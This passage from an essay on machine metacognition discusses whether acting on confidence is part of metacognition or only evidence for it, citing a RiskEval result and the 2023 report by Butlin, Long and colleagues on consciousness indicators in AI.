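The evidential description is more useful to a developer. Keeping only the answers above 50% confidence would leave 600, of which 550, or 92%, would be right. The developer needs to change the rule, and a verdict of "no metacognition" might lead her to work on the confidence signal instead. But the strict reading is more useful to a user who relies on the model by itself, because the model will keep giving her answers even when its confidence is low. Reporting the quality of the signal separately from its effect on behaviour would help both.

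If control is part of what metacognition is, a model that ignores penalties, as those in RiskEval did, has failed a direct test of metacognition. If control is only evidence for metacognition, the model's behaviour provides no sign of monitoring, but its stated confidence still might. If its confidence is also uninformative, neither view credits it with metacognition.

In a 2023 report on consciousness in AI, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted a version of the control requirement. They listed 14 properties, called *indicators*, that scientific theories of consciousness suggest a conscious AI system might have. They think a system with more of these indicators is a better candidate for consciousness. One indicator is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise. Another is agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions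 that has a strong disposition to update its beliefs in line with that monitoring.

Because the report lists these separately, a system that monitors without letting the result guide its beliefs or actions would have only the monitoring indicator. The model with the fixed refusal rule might not have even that one, because confidence in a trivia answer isn't the same as telling a perception from noise. The indicators also require a definition of metacognition that leaves consciousness out. If monitoring counted as metacognitive only when it produced conscious feelings, as Proust's reply about balance suggests, a researcher would have to establish that a system was conscious before using its metacognition as evidence of consciousness.
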